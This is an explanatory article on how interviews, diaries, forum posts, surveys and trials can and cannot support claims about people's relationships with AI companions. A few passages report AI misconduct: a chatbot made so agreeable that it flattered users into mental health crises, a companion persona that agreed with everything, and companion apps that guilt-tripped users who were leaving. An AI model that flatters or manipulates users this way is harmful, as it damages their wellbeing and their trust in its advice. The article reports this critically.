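# What First-Person and Qualitative Evidence Can Establish About Human Relationships with AI

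## Human relationships with AI and how they are studied

Some people treat an AI system as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. A system used this way is an AI companion, whether or not its developer intended that use. Psychologists, computer scientists and pollsters study these relationships, and much of what they know comes from users' own words in interviews, diaries, forum posts and questionnaires. AI developers also read these accounts when deciding how their models should treat people.

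The New York Times wrote about one such user, a nursing student who goes by the name Ayrin, in January and December 2025. In the summer of 2024, she used the settings of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, to tell it to respond as her boyfriend, whom she called Leo. Her husband was living thousands of miles away. According to the January article, the software could hold only about a week of conversation, after which Leo lost the details of their history and she had to start again. Each time, she cried with friends as if after a breakup. She was on her 20th version of Leo and was paying $200 a month for ChatGPT.

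According to the December article, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), Ayrin spent up to 56 hours a week with Leo before the relationship slowly ended. After changes to ChatGPT in January, Leo agreed with whatever she said, and she stopped trusting its advice. She had founded a Reddit forum, MyBoyfriendIsAI, and spent more and more time with people she met there. She fell in love with one of them, told her husband she wanted a divorce, and canceled her subscription in June. In the December article, the chatbot looks more like a stage on the way to a human partner, whereas a reader of the January article alone would probably have thought her trapped.

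### What people mean by a relationship with an AI

Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, designed for social and emotional conversation with a character who has a name and a personality. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, which people mostly use to write, code or look things up. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support often begins by accident, with general assistants. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, gets a sympathetic reply and comes back. The researchers compare this to how friendships form at work.

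Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, fits that description. She began in 2023 by using AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customized version of Claude, whom she calls Teddy, had declared their love for each other. "It just kind of happened," she told Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*. Users like Vera maintain their companions on products that can change, and *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes the strategies people use to create a companion, keep it stable and recover it after a change.

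Memory is a large part of what makes this feel like a relationship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, points to a shared past and to a companion that users can recognize from one session to the next. The same continuity makes memory failures painful, as Ayrin's resets were. It is disputed whether any of this amounts to attachment, meaning a bond that shows in seeking the other's company, relying on it and being distressed by its loss. People can feel such a bond without holding a mistaken belief about the machine. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) draws on work by Smith, Bradbury and Karney, who use the term "dual consciousness" for people who know that a chatbot cannot care about them and feel connected to it anyway.

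### How common these relationships are

The best counts come from representative samples, which pollsters select or weight to match the population on traits such as age and sex. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before starting a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants accounted for 68% of this use, and products made for companionship accounted for 5%.

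Other recent surveys give very different figures. In the United States, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) uses a May poll by a center at Elon University, and Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* uses a smaller poll from November 2025. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) uses a sample of 2,000. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of young people in 16 countries.

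| Survey | Who answered | Use or feeling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Oxford Internet Institute, December 2025 | UK adults who regularly use language models | Personal and emotional support, including help with decisions | 31% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
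| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses, amusement among them | 27% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | US adults | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% |
| Gallup, in Gault, November 2026 | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | AI as a companion | 33% |

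Sampling error cannot explain a gap this wide. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which gives the exact survey questions, reports a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Country and age matter, but question wording probably matters more. Among those the Elon researchers call companion users, two thirds had used AI to entertain themselves, while 20% had turned to it when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. In the Elon poll, 31% of companion users called their chatbot a friend, or roughly 8% of internet users.

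The narrow questions can also miss people who have a relationship with AI but decline the label. In an earlier study with the same main title, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers asked chatbot users to give their primary use and to describe the relationship in their own words. Of those who did not choose companionship as their primary use, 46.8% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". So if the subject is relationships and not amusement, 4% is probably low for the United States and 27% is certainly too high.

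Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. For companionship, the figures are 7% and 1%. Only 3% of US adults use Character.AI, so research on users of companion apps covers a small and unusual part of the population that turns to AI for comfort.

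### How researchers study them

Much of the research uses first-person evidence, meaning what people say about their own experience, whether as researchers, diarists, interviewees or forum members. Much of it is also qualitative, interpreting accounts and observations rather than measuring quantities. The two categories overlap, but some first-person evidence is quantitative, such as ticked boxes in a survey.

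In an auto-ethnography, researchers analyze their own recorded experience as part of a wider culture or practice. They draw on notes, saved conversations and memories, and usually write the result as a narrative with commentary. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* includes its first author's account of a bond with an AI agent, Liv. In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025), the researchers examine their own guilt and excitement about using AI. *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) is close to an auto-ethnography. Marigold, who studies relationships and has been married for 20 years, made a Replika boyfriend named Nate and used her own experience of chatting with him for a few weeks as a case study.

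Most interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer works from a list of questions but can follow up on an answer. The protocol in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) takes about an hour and includes questions about conflicts with the companion, moments of closeness, and anything the participant would like to say to the company. Researchers label passages of the transcripts by theme, and a finding is typically a theme supported by quotations. A single study can include both positive and negative themes. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), one participant credits a Replika with a quick and powerful effect on their mental health, while three Replika users report disturbing episodes during roleplay.

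In a diary study, participants record events or feelings at or near the time they happen, over days or weeks. An entry in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* might be a screenshot of a bedtime chat above an unfinished sentence, which the participant completes to say what the chat was about and how it felt. Some researchers use the word "diary" more loosely. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), participants had a week to answer 13 prompts about key moments from any point in the relationship. The screenshots date from those moments, but participants commented on them later, from memory.

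For a forum analysis, researchers collect posts that people wrote for one another and sort them by topic or tone, by hand or with software. The main advantage is that nobody prompted the posts. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzes Ayrin's forum in this way. The findings depend heavily on which posts are included. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi drew on 24 Reddit forums to gather more than 3,300 posts in which users disclosed a romance with an AI. *Me and My Bot* (2026) points out that a collection selected for romance cannot show how much of the talk on such forums concerns users' own relationships.

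Surveys ask many people the same fixed questions and produce a table with one row per person. Pollsters use them to estimate how common something is, but researchers also survey the users of a single product, sometimes more than once. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

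In chat-log analysis, researchers classify conversations that users have donated or that a company has collected from its own product. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of all interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, a small share of a huge number. Researchers can also use logs to correct what people say about themselves, which is why the 2025 *Rise of AI Companions* pairs donated chats with survey answers. But logs record only the exchange between the user and the model, not what the user did after closing the app.

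### Randomized trials and correlation

In a randomized trial, researchers change what participants do, rather than only observing them or asking them questions as in the methods so far. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group of participants chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day while another did a different daily task. The researchers interviewed participants at the start and the end. They asked for the chat logs only at the end, since people may talk differently if they expect someone to read what they say.

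In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, as if by coin toss. Because chance assignment is unrelated to loneliness, age or curiosity about AI, the groups start out alike on average, given enough people, even in traits that nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would readily produce, the thing the researchers varied very likely caused the difference.

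The group without the chatbot is the control group. Researchers use it to estimate what would have happened to the other participants without the chatbot. The choice of control determines what a trial can measure. If the control group does a different daily task, the trial compares having a companion chatbot with not having one. Shi and colleagues describe a 28-day study in which all 981 participants talked to ChatGPT and only the topics differed, with some participants discussing personal topics and others impersonal ones. That design can isolate the effect of personal conversation, but it has no group that went without AI. Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth of the model. All of these are controlled studies, which compare groups that differ in a known way.

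Without randomization, researchers usually have a correlation, meaning that two things tend to go together across people. Gallup respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers warned they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or other circumstances explain both. Vera's life shows how other circumstances could explain both. She moved away from her friends and family, and her husband works a lot. That could make a person lonely and also make a chatbot attractive, even if loneliness and chatbot use had no effect on each other.

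Surveying the same people twice helps to establish whether companion use or lower well-being came first, but another factor could still cause both. For example, an illness that keeps someone at home for a year could lower their well-being and keep them on the app. The subtitle of *Living with AI Companions* uses "predicts" to link sustained companionship to lower well-being, which is a weaker claim than "causes".

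### The developer's problem

In the January article, which the NZ Herald carried, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company was monitoring relationships such as Ayrin's while it worked on how ChatGPT behaves. Such monitoring is understandable, but its results could be hard to interpret, because the company could hear that its model comforted some users and trapped others, and both reports would be credible on their face. In the Elon poll, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, 35% said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 15% said it at times makes them feel less in touch with reality. These groups may overlap.

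A company could make its model less warm, limit its memory, have it steer people toward friends, or leave it alone. Any of these choices could hurt somebody. In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app. Users grieved, and its maker began restoring the feature within weeks. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, most of the users in a study by Banks described the shutdown as a death. In early 2025, OpenAI made changes that the Times found were meant to keep people coming back every day. They made the chatbot so agreeable that some users had mental health crises. Ayrin, who had wanted Leo to tell her when she was wrong, drifted away from him.

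A developer's model behavior policy consists of its rules for how its model should act toward users and the training, tests and release decisions that apply those rules. Individual settings can only partly adapt such a policy to each user. A memory limit that keeps one person from growing dependent will put another through the breakup that Ayrin went through every week. The developer has to decide how much an account like hers, or a thousand like it, should change a rule that applies to millions of people who never wrote in.

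## Deciding what claim the evidence must support

How much weight a developer should give an account like Ayrin's depends on the claim it is meant to support. Suppose a forum post says, "My AI partner cured my loneliness and I see friends more." The post is decent evidence that an AI companion can help somebody, but even if it is sincere, it is nearly worthless as evidence that AI companions generally reduce loneliness.

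### Six claims that one account can seem to support

The easiest claim to establish is that something happens at all. One case is enough, if it is real and the person describes it correctly. One case can also refute a generalization, as the social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg argued in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). He used the philosopher Karl Popper's example that a single black swan disproves the statement that all swans are white. Vera's story also disproves a generalization, that people fall in love only with chatbots they set up as partners.

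The generalization has to be about everyone, though. Vera's story doesn't refute the claim that most AI romances begin on companion apps. Flyvbjerg also advised looking for a case where the generalization should hold if it holds anywhere. If heavy use of an AI companion always drew people away from human company, Ayrin should have withdrawn from it, but instead found new friends and a human partner.

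First-person accounts are most useful for learning what an experience is like, much of which message counts miss. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, with some extra reassurance, or with a central role in how a person manages emotion. Someone has to ask the person to find out which applies. A single sincere account can establish what the relationship was like for the speaker, within limits that psychologists and philosophers have tested, but not what it is like for users in general.

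A claim about how something comes about needs more evidence than a user's account. If a user says that the companion's memory made the bond possible, researchers could test this by varying the memory and holding the rest constant, or by following events closely enough to rule out other explanations. Researchers can use the account as a source of ideas to test. *Human 2.0?* describes a project in which researchers read Reddit posts about Replika, interviewed 21 users, and used the themes they found, such as constant availability and a risk of addiction, to design a survey. An account can also rule out a mechanism, for instance if the user fell in love before the product had any memory.

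To learn how common something is, researchers have to count cases in a sample that represents the population. A single account shows only that at least one case exists. Even a good count depends on who decides what to count, so chat logs and users' own reports can give very different results. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that 92.9% of people showed companionship-style behavior in their chat logs, while only 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship.

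The average effect of AI companions is the average difference between how users fare and how the same users would have fared without them. No user can observe both outcomes. Collecting more accounts does not show how users would have fared without a companion, even if researchers quantify those accounts. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions to test whether loneliness predicts intimacy with the companion, and they caution that data collected at a single time limit what they can conclude about causes. Conversely, a trial that finds no average effect does not show that a user who felt helped is wrong, because benefits to some participants may have canceled out harm to others.

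Whether the relationship is good for the person is partly a question of value. Philosophers disagree about whether a life goes well because it feels good, because the person gets what they want, or because it contains things such as friendship and knowledge. A contented user who has an AI companion and no friends might do well by the first two standards and badly by the last. Speakers know best what they want, but they are much less reliable about how things will turn out, and a judgment they make partway through a relationship can change, as Ayrin's did.

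### Grading the post

The word "cured" contains several claims: that the user was lonely, that they no longer are, that the AI partner made the difference, and that the relief will last. "I see friends more" describes behavior, which could be confirmed with a calendar. Because "and" joins the two statements, readers may assume that the partner also led the user to see friends more, although the user never says so.

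| What a reader might conclude | Kind of claim | Grade for the post alone | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user feels less lonely now | What it is like | Good | The same answer on several ordinary days |
| A person with an AI partner can become less lonely | That it happens | Fair to good | More detail, or a friend who knew the user before |
| The user sees friends more often | That it happens | Fair | A calendar, or the friends |
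| The AI partner caused the change | How it comes about | Weak | The order of events, and what else changed |
| The relationship is good for the user | Whether it is good | Weak | A follow-up a year later, and a stated standard |
| Many users have this experience | How common it is | None | A representative survey |
| AI partners reduce loneliness | Average effect | Almost none | A randomized trial |

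The grade for causation is low mainly because the second half of the post says the user was seeing friends more, which is itself a good remedy for loneliness. The user may have made friends at a new job, felt less lonely, and credited the partner who was there every evening. The post is also consistent with the partner having given the user the confidence to call people.

A reader also should not assume that the two benefits usually occur together. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on research in which one improved and the other worsened. If that pattern is common, the user's post is still true but describes an exception.

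### The argument for first-person authority

The top grade in the table rests on a principle that philosophers call first-person authority. It is the presumption that people who sincerely state what they think or feel are right, unless there is a particular reason to doubt them. Applied to the post, the argument goes:

1. "I feel less lonely" is a statement about the speaker's own state of mind.
2. The speaker has a kind of access to that state that nobody else has. Other people must infer it from behavior, while the speaker feels it.
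3. This access is reliable, so people who sincerely judge that they feel less lonely usually do.
4. The speaker is sincere and uses the words as readers do.
5. Therefore, readers should believe the speaker, and should prefer the speaker's word to an outsider's guess.

The argument is strong partly because there is no better instrument. A psychologist who doubted the user would probably give them a loneliness questionnaire, which also relies on the user's own report. But the argument applies to very little of the post. Users have no special access to whether the AI partner caused their feelings, because the cause of a feeling is not itself something they feel.

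Some philosophers also reject the idea that people have a special kind of access to their own thoughts. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) presents Peter Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access theory. According to this theory, people work out what they themselves think in much the same way as they work out what others think, but with more evidence, such as their own inner speech and mental images. The user would still know more about their loneliness than a stranger does, but they could misread the evidence.

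### Errors about causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the classic evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own behavior. In one study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

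People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. In another study, students watched a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, which made them dislike his accent and appearance, but they reported that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. Someone who says they fell for an AI companion because of its lovely voice could be making the same mistake.

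Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a reaction. These explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An AI partner is a very noticeable and plausible cause of reduced loneliness, so a user who feels less lonely will probably credit it whether the real cause was the AI partner, better sleep or a new job.

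Nisbett and Wilson's findings have limits, partly because they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. The participants also reacted only once, to something that hardly mattered to them. Someone who has used an AI companion for a year has more to reason from, having had good and bad weeks both with the app and without it.

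In choice-blindness experiments, people often explained choices they had not made, without noticing the switch. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 participants saw pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand back the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 13% of these rounds, or 26% if later signs of having noticed are counted. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a detection rate of 27.5% in a similar experiment with 80 people.

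Johansson and his colleagues compared people's explanations of their real choices with their explanations of switched ones, and found no significant difference in certainty, specificity or emotion. A reader of testimony therefore can't count on vivid detail to separate true explanations from invented ones. In a later thesis, Vogel shows that participants miss false feedback even when told to look for it.

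These experiments show that people easily give sincere, fluent reasons that had nothing to do with what they did, and that finding carries over to relationships with AI. But the participants looked at strangers for only a few seconds, so the results give no reason to think Vera might not notice if someone replaced Teddy. Users of AI companions are quick to complain when an update changes a companion's personality.

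### Errors about one's own feelings

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes first-person authority even when its defenders limit it to what people feel and concede that people can be wrong about the causes. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make large mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect carefully. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He examines himself honestly and tells her he isn't angry, but he is wrong, and she can see the anger in his face. He also points out that people find it hard to answer basic questions about an emotion they are having, such as whether they feel it in the body.

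Daniel Haybron, a philosopher who works on happiness, applied similar doubts to well-being in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007). He describes people who live with a noisy refrigerator and stop hearing it. When the compressor shuts off, they notice the silence and realize they have a headache. Haybron thinks moods such as low-level tension can likewise shape how a person's life feels without their noticing. People can also forget how they used to feel, and they often don't notice changes in their own opinions.

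Loneliness is probably harder to notice than a toothache but easier to notice than Haybron's hum. A person who cries when an AI companion loses its memory knows that they are upset, but a person who reports that they are no longer lonely is summarizing weeks of moods. A pleasant conversation every night could improve their evenings without their noticing that they still feel generally flat. A user who is ashamed of the relationship might instead overlook how much calmer they have become.

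Trials also rely on self-report, because researchers usually measure loneliness by asking participants about it. If everyone in both groups overlooks the same amount of unhappiness, the error cancels when researchers compare the groups' scores. But it does not cancel if talking to a chatbot about feelings every day changes how people notice or describe them.

### What a better interview can recover

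In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) describe a common view, held from the behaviorists to Schwitzgebel, that people become confused as soon as they try to report their experience. They reply that critics and defenders of introspection may define knowledge differently and expect different things from it. Petitmengin and other colleagues also tested whether people can report their experience better with help.

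*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 students. Each was supposed to get three switched photographs. For two of them, the experimenter asked as usual why the student had chosen the face. For the other, the experimenter laid the photograph face down and first interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer guided the student back to the moment of choosing and asked what happened, what they looked at first, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why, because that question tends to produce justifications and general beliefs. Whenever a student started explaining the choice, the interviewer brought them back to that moment.

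Students detected the switch in 80% of the trials with a guided interview (20 of 25) and in 33% of those without one (16 of 48). Without guidance, they talked about the faces, saying for example that one was smiling, whereas with guidance they described what they had done, such as imagining how the woman would react if they said hello.

This is a large difference, but the 80% includes students who mentioned their suspicion only at the end, some of them after the experimenter had revealed the trick. Students noticed the switch at once in 32% of guided trials and 10% of unguided ones. The interviewer also knew about each switch. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who did not know, but decided against it to stay close to the original experiment. They argue that the questions contained no hints about the faces, and that this can be checked in the recordings.

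A more basic limitation is that the experiment showed improved memory for what students saw and did, but not that the reasons they gave were the real causes of their choices. A student who spends half an hour recalling a face will remember it better, and so will notice when a different one turns up. An account of a particular evening, drawn out by questions about what happened, therefore deserves more weight than an answer to "Why do you love your companion?" Forum posts are written without an interviewer, and many of them answer the second kind of question.

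### How much a report should change a belief

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a report as a number. It is how probable the report is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

*Likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false)*

A reader multiplies the ratio by the odds they gave the claim beforehand, so a report with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind.

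Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1:4) that the AI partner reduced this user's loneliness. Suppose also that 60% of users whose partner helped would say so, as would 20% of users whose partner did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, so the user's saying it helped raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. The reader should now take the claim much more seriously, but still think it slightly more likely to be false than true.

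These numbers are all invented, and in practice the second percentage is the hardest to estimate. Nisbett and Wilson's work is a reason to set it high, because people readily credit a plausible cause that had no effect. If 50% of the users whose partner did not help would credit it anyway, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability reaches only 23%.

The same post has a different ratio for each claim. If the claim is that AI partners reduce loneliness on average, somebody on a forum with thousands of members would almost certainly write such a post whether the average effect were positive, zero or negative. The probability of seeing one is close to 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is also close to 1, even if the user is honest. The same sentence would be slightly stronger evidence if a researcher had heard it from one user picked at random, because a random user is less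 likely to report a cure if cures are rare. Several reports can be stronger evidence than a single report, but only to the extent that they do not share the same errors.

### When "attachment" means more than the speaker said

Researchers can also change what kind of claim testimony makes when they summarize it. A user who writes "I'm so attached to him" is describing a feeling, and readers have good reason to believe it. In psychology, though, "attachment" is a theoretical term. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists the four functions of a stable bond in classic attachment theory: a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven when distressed, uses it as a secure base for exploring, and feels distress when separated from it. A researcher who files the user's post under "attachment" therefore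 turns a description of a feeling into a claim about how the bond works. A developer who reads the summary may then assume that the user depends on the companion roughly as a child depends on a parent.

Loose definitions make this easy. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use of conversational AI* defines AI attachment as the emotional bond that users develop through repeated interactions, which could cover a student's fondness for a good study aid. In the research reported in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, participants rated the strength of the bond they felt. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. The scale measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place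 of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. A person could presumably score high on all of these without using the AI as a secure base.

In a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues compared labels such as "attachment" and "addiction" with what researchers had measured. According to Dolan, they examined 12 original studies of robots, scripted chatbots and newer conversational systems. They concluded that people do form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioral addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence that the students felt comforted, which is only part of what attachment theory requires.

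The review has weaknesses. Impram and colleagues lost the records of their original literature search and reconstructed the set of studies, which is not exhaustive and includes nothing later than 2025. Failing to demonstrate attachment also doesn't show that there is none. *Human-AI attachment*, another review, cites studies in which Replika evoked behavior similar to attachment between people. Ayrin's tears after each reset look like separation distress, and her hours with Leo look like a wish to stay close. One well-documented case of a bond that served all four functions would prove that attachment to an AI is possible, though not that it is common.

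Time spent with a companion is ambiguous evidence of closeness because some companies work to prolong it. Harvard's D3 institute describes an audit by Julian De Freitas of five major companion platforms, all of which used manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty, when users signaled that they were about to leave. A user who stays for another half hour may feel close to the companion or may just find it awkward to leave.

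"Addiction" raises the same problem with higher stakes, since it names a disorder. As Dolan explains, problematic use involves losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Some researchers define addiction using another disputed term, attachment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* quotes a definition of AI addiction as excessive attachment that is difficult to stop. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a tool to get things done. They may also count ordinary affection as a symptom, since people generally feel bad when they are apart from someone they love. *Can Generative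 AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

Someone who writes "I'm addicted to my AI boyfriend" may mean any of these things. To tell which, a reader would need to know whether the person has tried and failed to cut back, and what they have given up. Ayrin's 56 hours a week are a good reason to ask, but a reader can't infer either answer from the number alone.

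## Reading auto-ethnographies, interviews and diaries

If a woman writes in a forum post that she is addicted to her AI boyfriend, readers have no way to find out whether she has tried to cut back. An interviewer could ask her, a diary study might record her attempts as they happen, and a researcher writing an auto-ethnography about her own AI companion could check her notes. All three methods can provide more information than a forum post if researchers use them carefully. A paper's methods section usually includes enough detail for readers to judge whether they did.

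### The dispute over auto-ethnography

Auto-ethnographers turn their own recorded experience into a narrative. *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* describes the method as autobiography combined with ethnography, the close study of how a group lives. Practitioners disagree about what the narrative is for.

Carolyn Ellis and Arthur Bochner, who did much to establish auto-ethnography in the United States, favor an evocative form in which the writer tells a story with scenes, dialogue and feelings, so that readers can sense what the experience was like and compare it with their own lives. In *Analytic Autoethnography* (2006), the sociologist Leon Anderson argued for a more conventional alternative. He wanted the researcher to be a full member of the group and visible in the text, but also to gather data from other members and use the case to develop a theory of broader social phenomena. Ellis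 and Bochner replied that this would tame the method by turning unsettling stories back into ordinary social science.

Sara Delamont, a British sociologist, thinks researchers should study other people rather than themselves. In *Arguments against Auto-Ethnography* (2007), she called auto-ethnography lazy and doubted that academics are interesting enough to study. She also argued that people are bad at noticing what is familiar to them, and that writers can hardly publish their own stories without exposing others who appear in them. Accounts of AI companions raise the same privacy problem because they tend to include spouses and friends, even though the AI itself has no privacy to violate.

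Anderson's rule about gathering data from others answers the charge of laziness. Defenders of the evocative form reply that one life, honestly told, can show how a culture feels from the inside. Researchers studying AI companions also have a practical defence, since the conversations are private and users may not want to describe all of them to a stranger. Lai and Cheon (2026) give this as one reason for including a diary in *Fast-food Intimacy*, their study of a Chinese AI boyfriend. They wanted to know how censorship interrupts sexual conversation, and several interviewees felt unable or unwilling to talk about it. Delamont's objection is therefore strong against researchers who only look inward, but much weaker against those who can compare their own experience with other people's.

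### Dated notes, saved logs and contrary episodes

A reader can check an auto-ethnography by asking whether the writer dated the notes, kept the conversations, and reported episodes that don't fit the conclusion. Dated notes show what the writer thought before knowing how things would turn out. Logs show what the chatbot wrote rather than what the writer remembers. Including contrary episodes suggests that the writer didn't pick only the entries that suited the argument.

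By these standards, Lai and Cheon did well. The boyfriend, With-you, is a character on Soul, a social and dating app, and the same character serves every user. Lai chatted with it daily from March to June 2025 and wrote about 30 diary entries of 200 to 300 words each. The entries include timestamps, passages copied from the chat, and notes on her mood before and after. The paper also explains that a screenshot shows American times because Lai was in the United States.

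One diary entry is favorable to the boyfriend. After a man on Soul's voice chat called her a pig for sleeping late, Lai wrote that the AI was not particularly smart but at least respectful. Other entries are much more negative. She felt angry and betrayed when she found women on the app calling themselves With-you's wife. When she told it her weight, it replied that this was impossible. When she made a sexual joke, the app withdrew her message mid-conversation, which she found humiliating.

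These entries are good evidence that the app can interrupt an intimate conversation and that the interruption can hurt. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Lai wrote 30 entries over four months, about one every four days, and people are more likely to write on days when something happened. The findings quote seven entries, only one of them mainly favorable. Lai was also the user, the diarist and the lead author, and she used the app as an observer, whereas someone like Vera fell in love without planning to study it. The 16 interviews help by adding other people's accounts. Three interviewees shared Lai's discomfort at how quickly With-you became affectionate, but another valued getting an instant reply at 2 a.m.

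*Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* is harder to check. Three of its authors describe their own use of AI assistants at work. They list their material as observations, conversations with each other and with colleagues, and experiments with the tools, and don't mention dated notes or saved chats. They report that one of them took to AI eagerly in 2023, another remains deeply uncomfortable using it for work, and a third worried about personal data and about losing his own writing style. But the abstract describes a shift from guilt to empowerment over a year, which doesn't fit the uncomfortable author well. Without dated notes, readers also can't tell how guilty the others felt at the start. People who have come to like a tool may remember more early guilt than they felt because it makes a better story, or they may have forgotten some of it.

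### How interviewers choose people and questions

Nobody has a list of everyone with an AI companion, so interviewers can't choose participants from one at random. They look for people who have had the experience and can describe it. For *Large Language Lovers*, the researchers first approached people who had filled in their survey and volunteered for an interview, then privately messaged ten TikTok users whose profiles focused on AI companionship. They interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women, for 60 to 80 minutes each. Someone who runs a TikTok account about her companion will have a lot to say about it, but she is probably not a typical user.

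Paid research also attracts impostors. The survey behind those interviews drew 502 responses, and the researchers kept 43. They removed duplicates, people who failed attention checks, and respondents who gave their companion's name as "ChatGPT" or "Grok". They also judged whether the remaining answers were plausible, and flagged people who reported relationships lasting several years, because general-purpose chatbots were so new. This was sensible, but the researchers' idea of a believable relationship partly determined whom they included. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, interviewed a woman who might have been flagged because she had spent three years with an AI she made herself.

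Wang and colleagues included a comparison group, which most of these studies lack. Of their 23 interviewees, 12 had relationships with an AI and 11 were ordinary AI users, six of whom had played romantic video games. Researchers who interview only people in love with an AI can learn what those people have in common, but not whether it sets them apart from everyone else.

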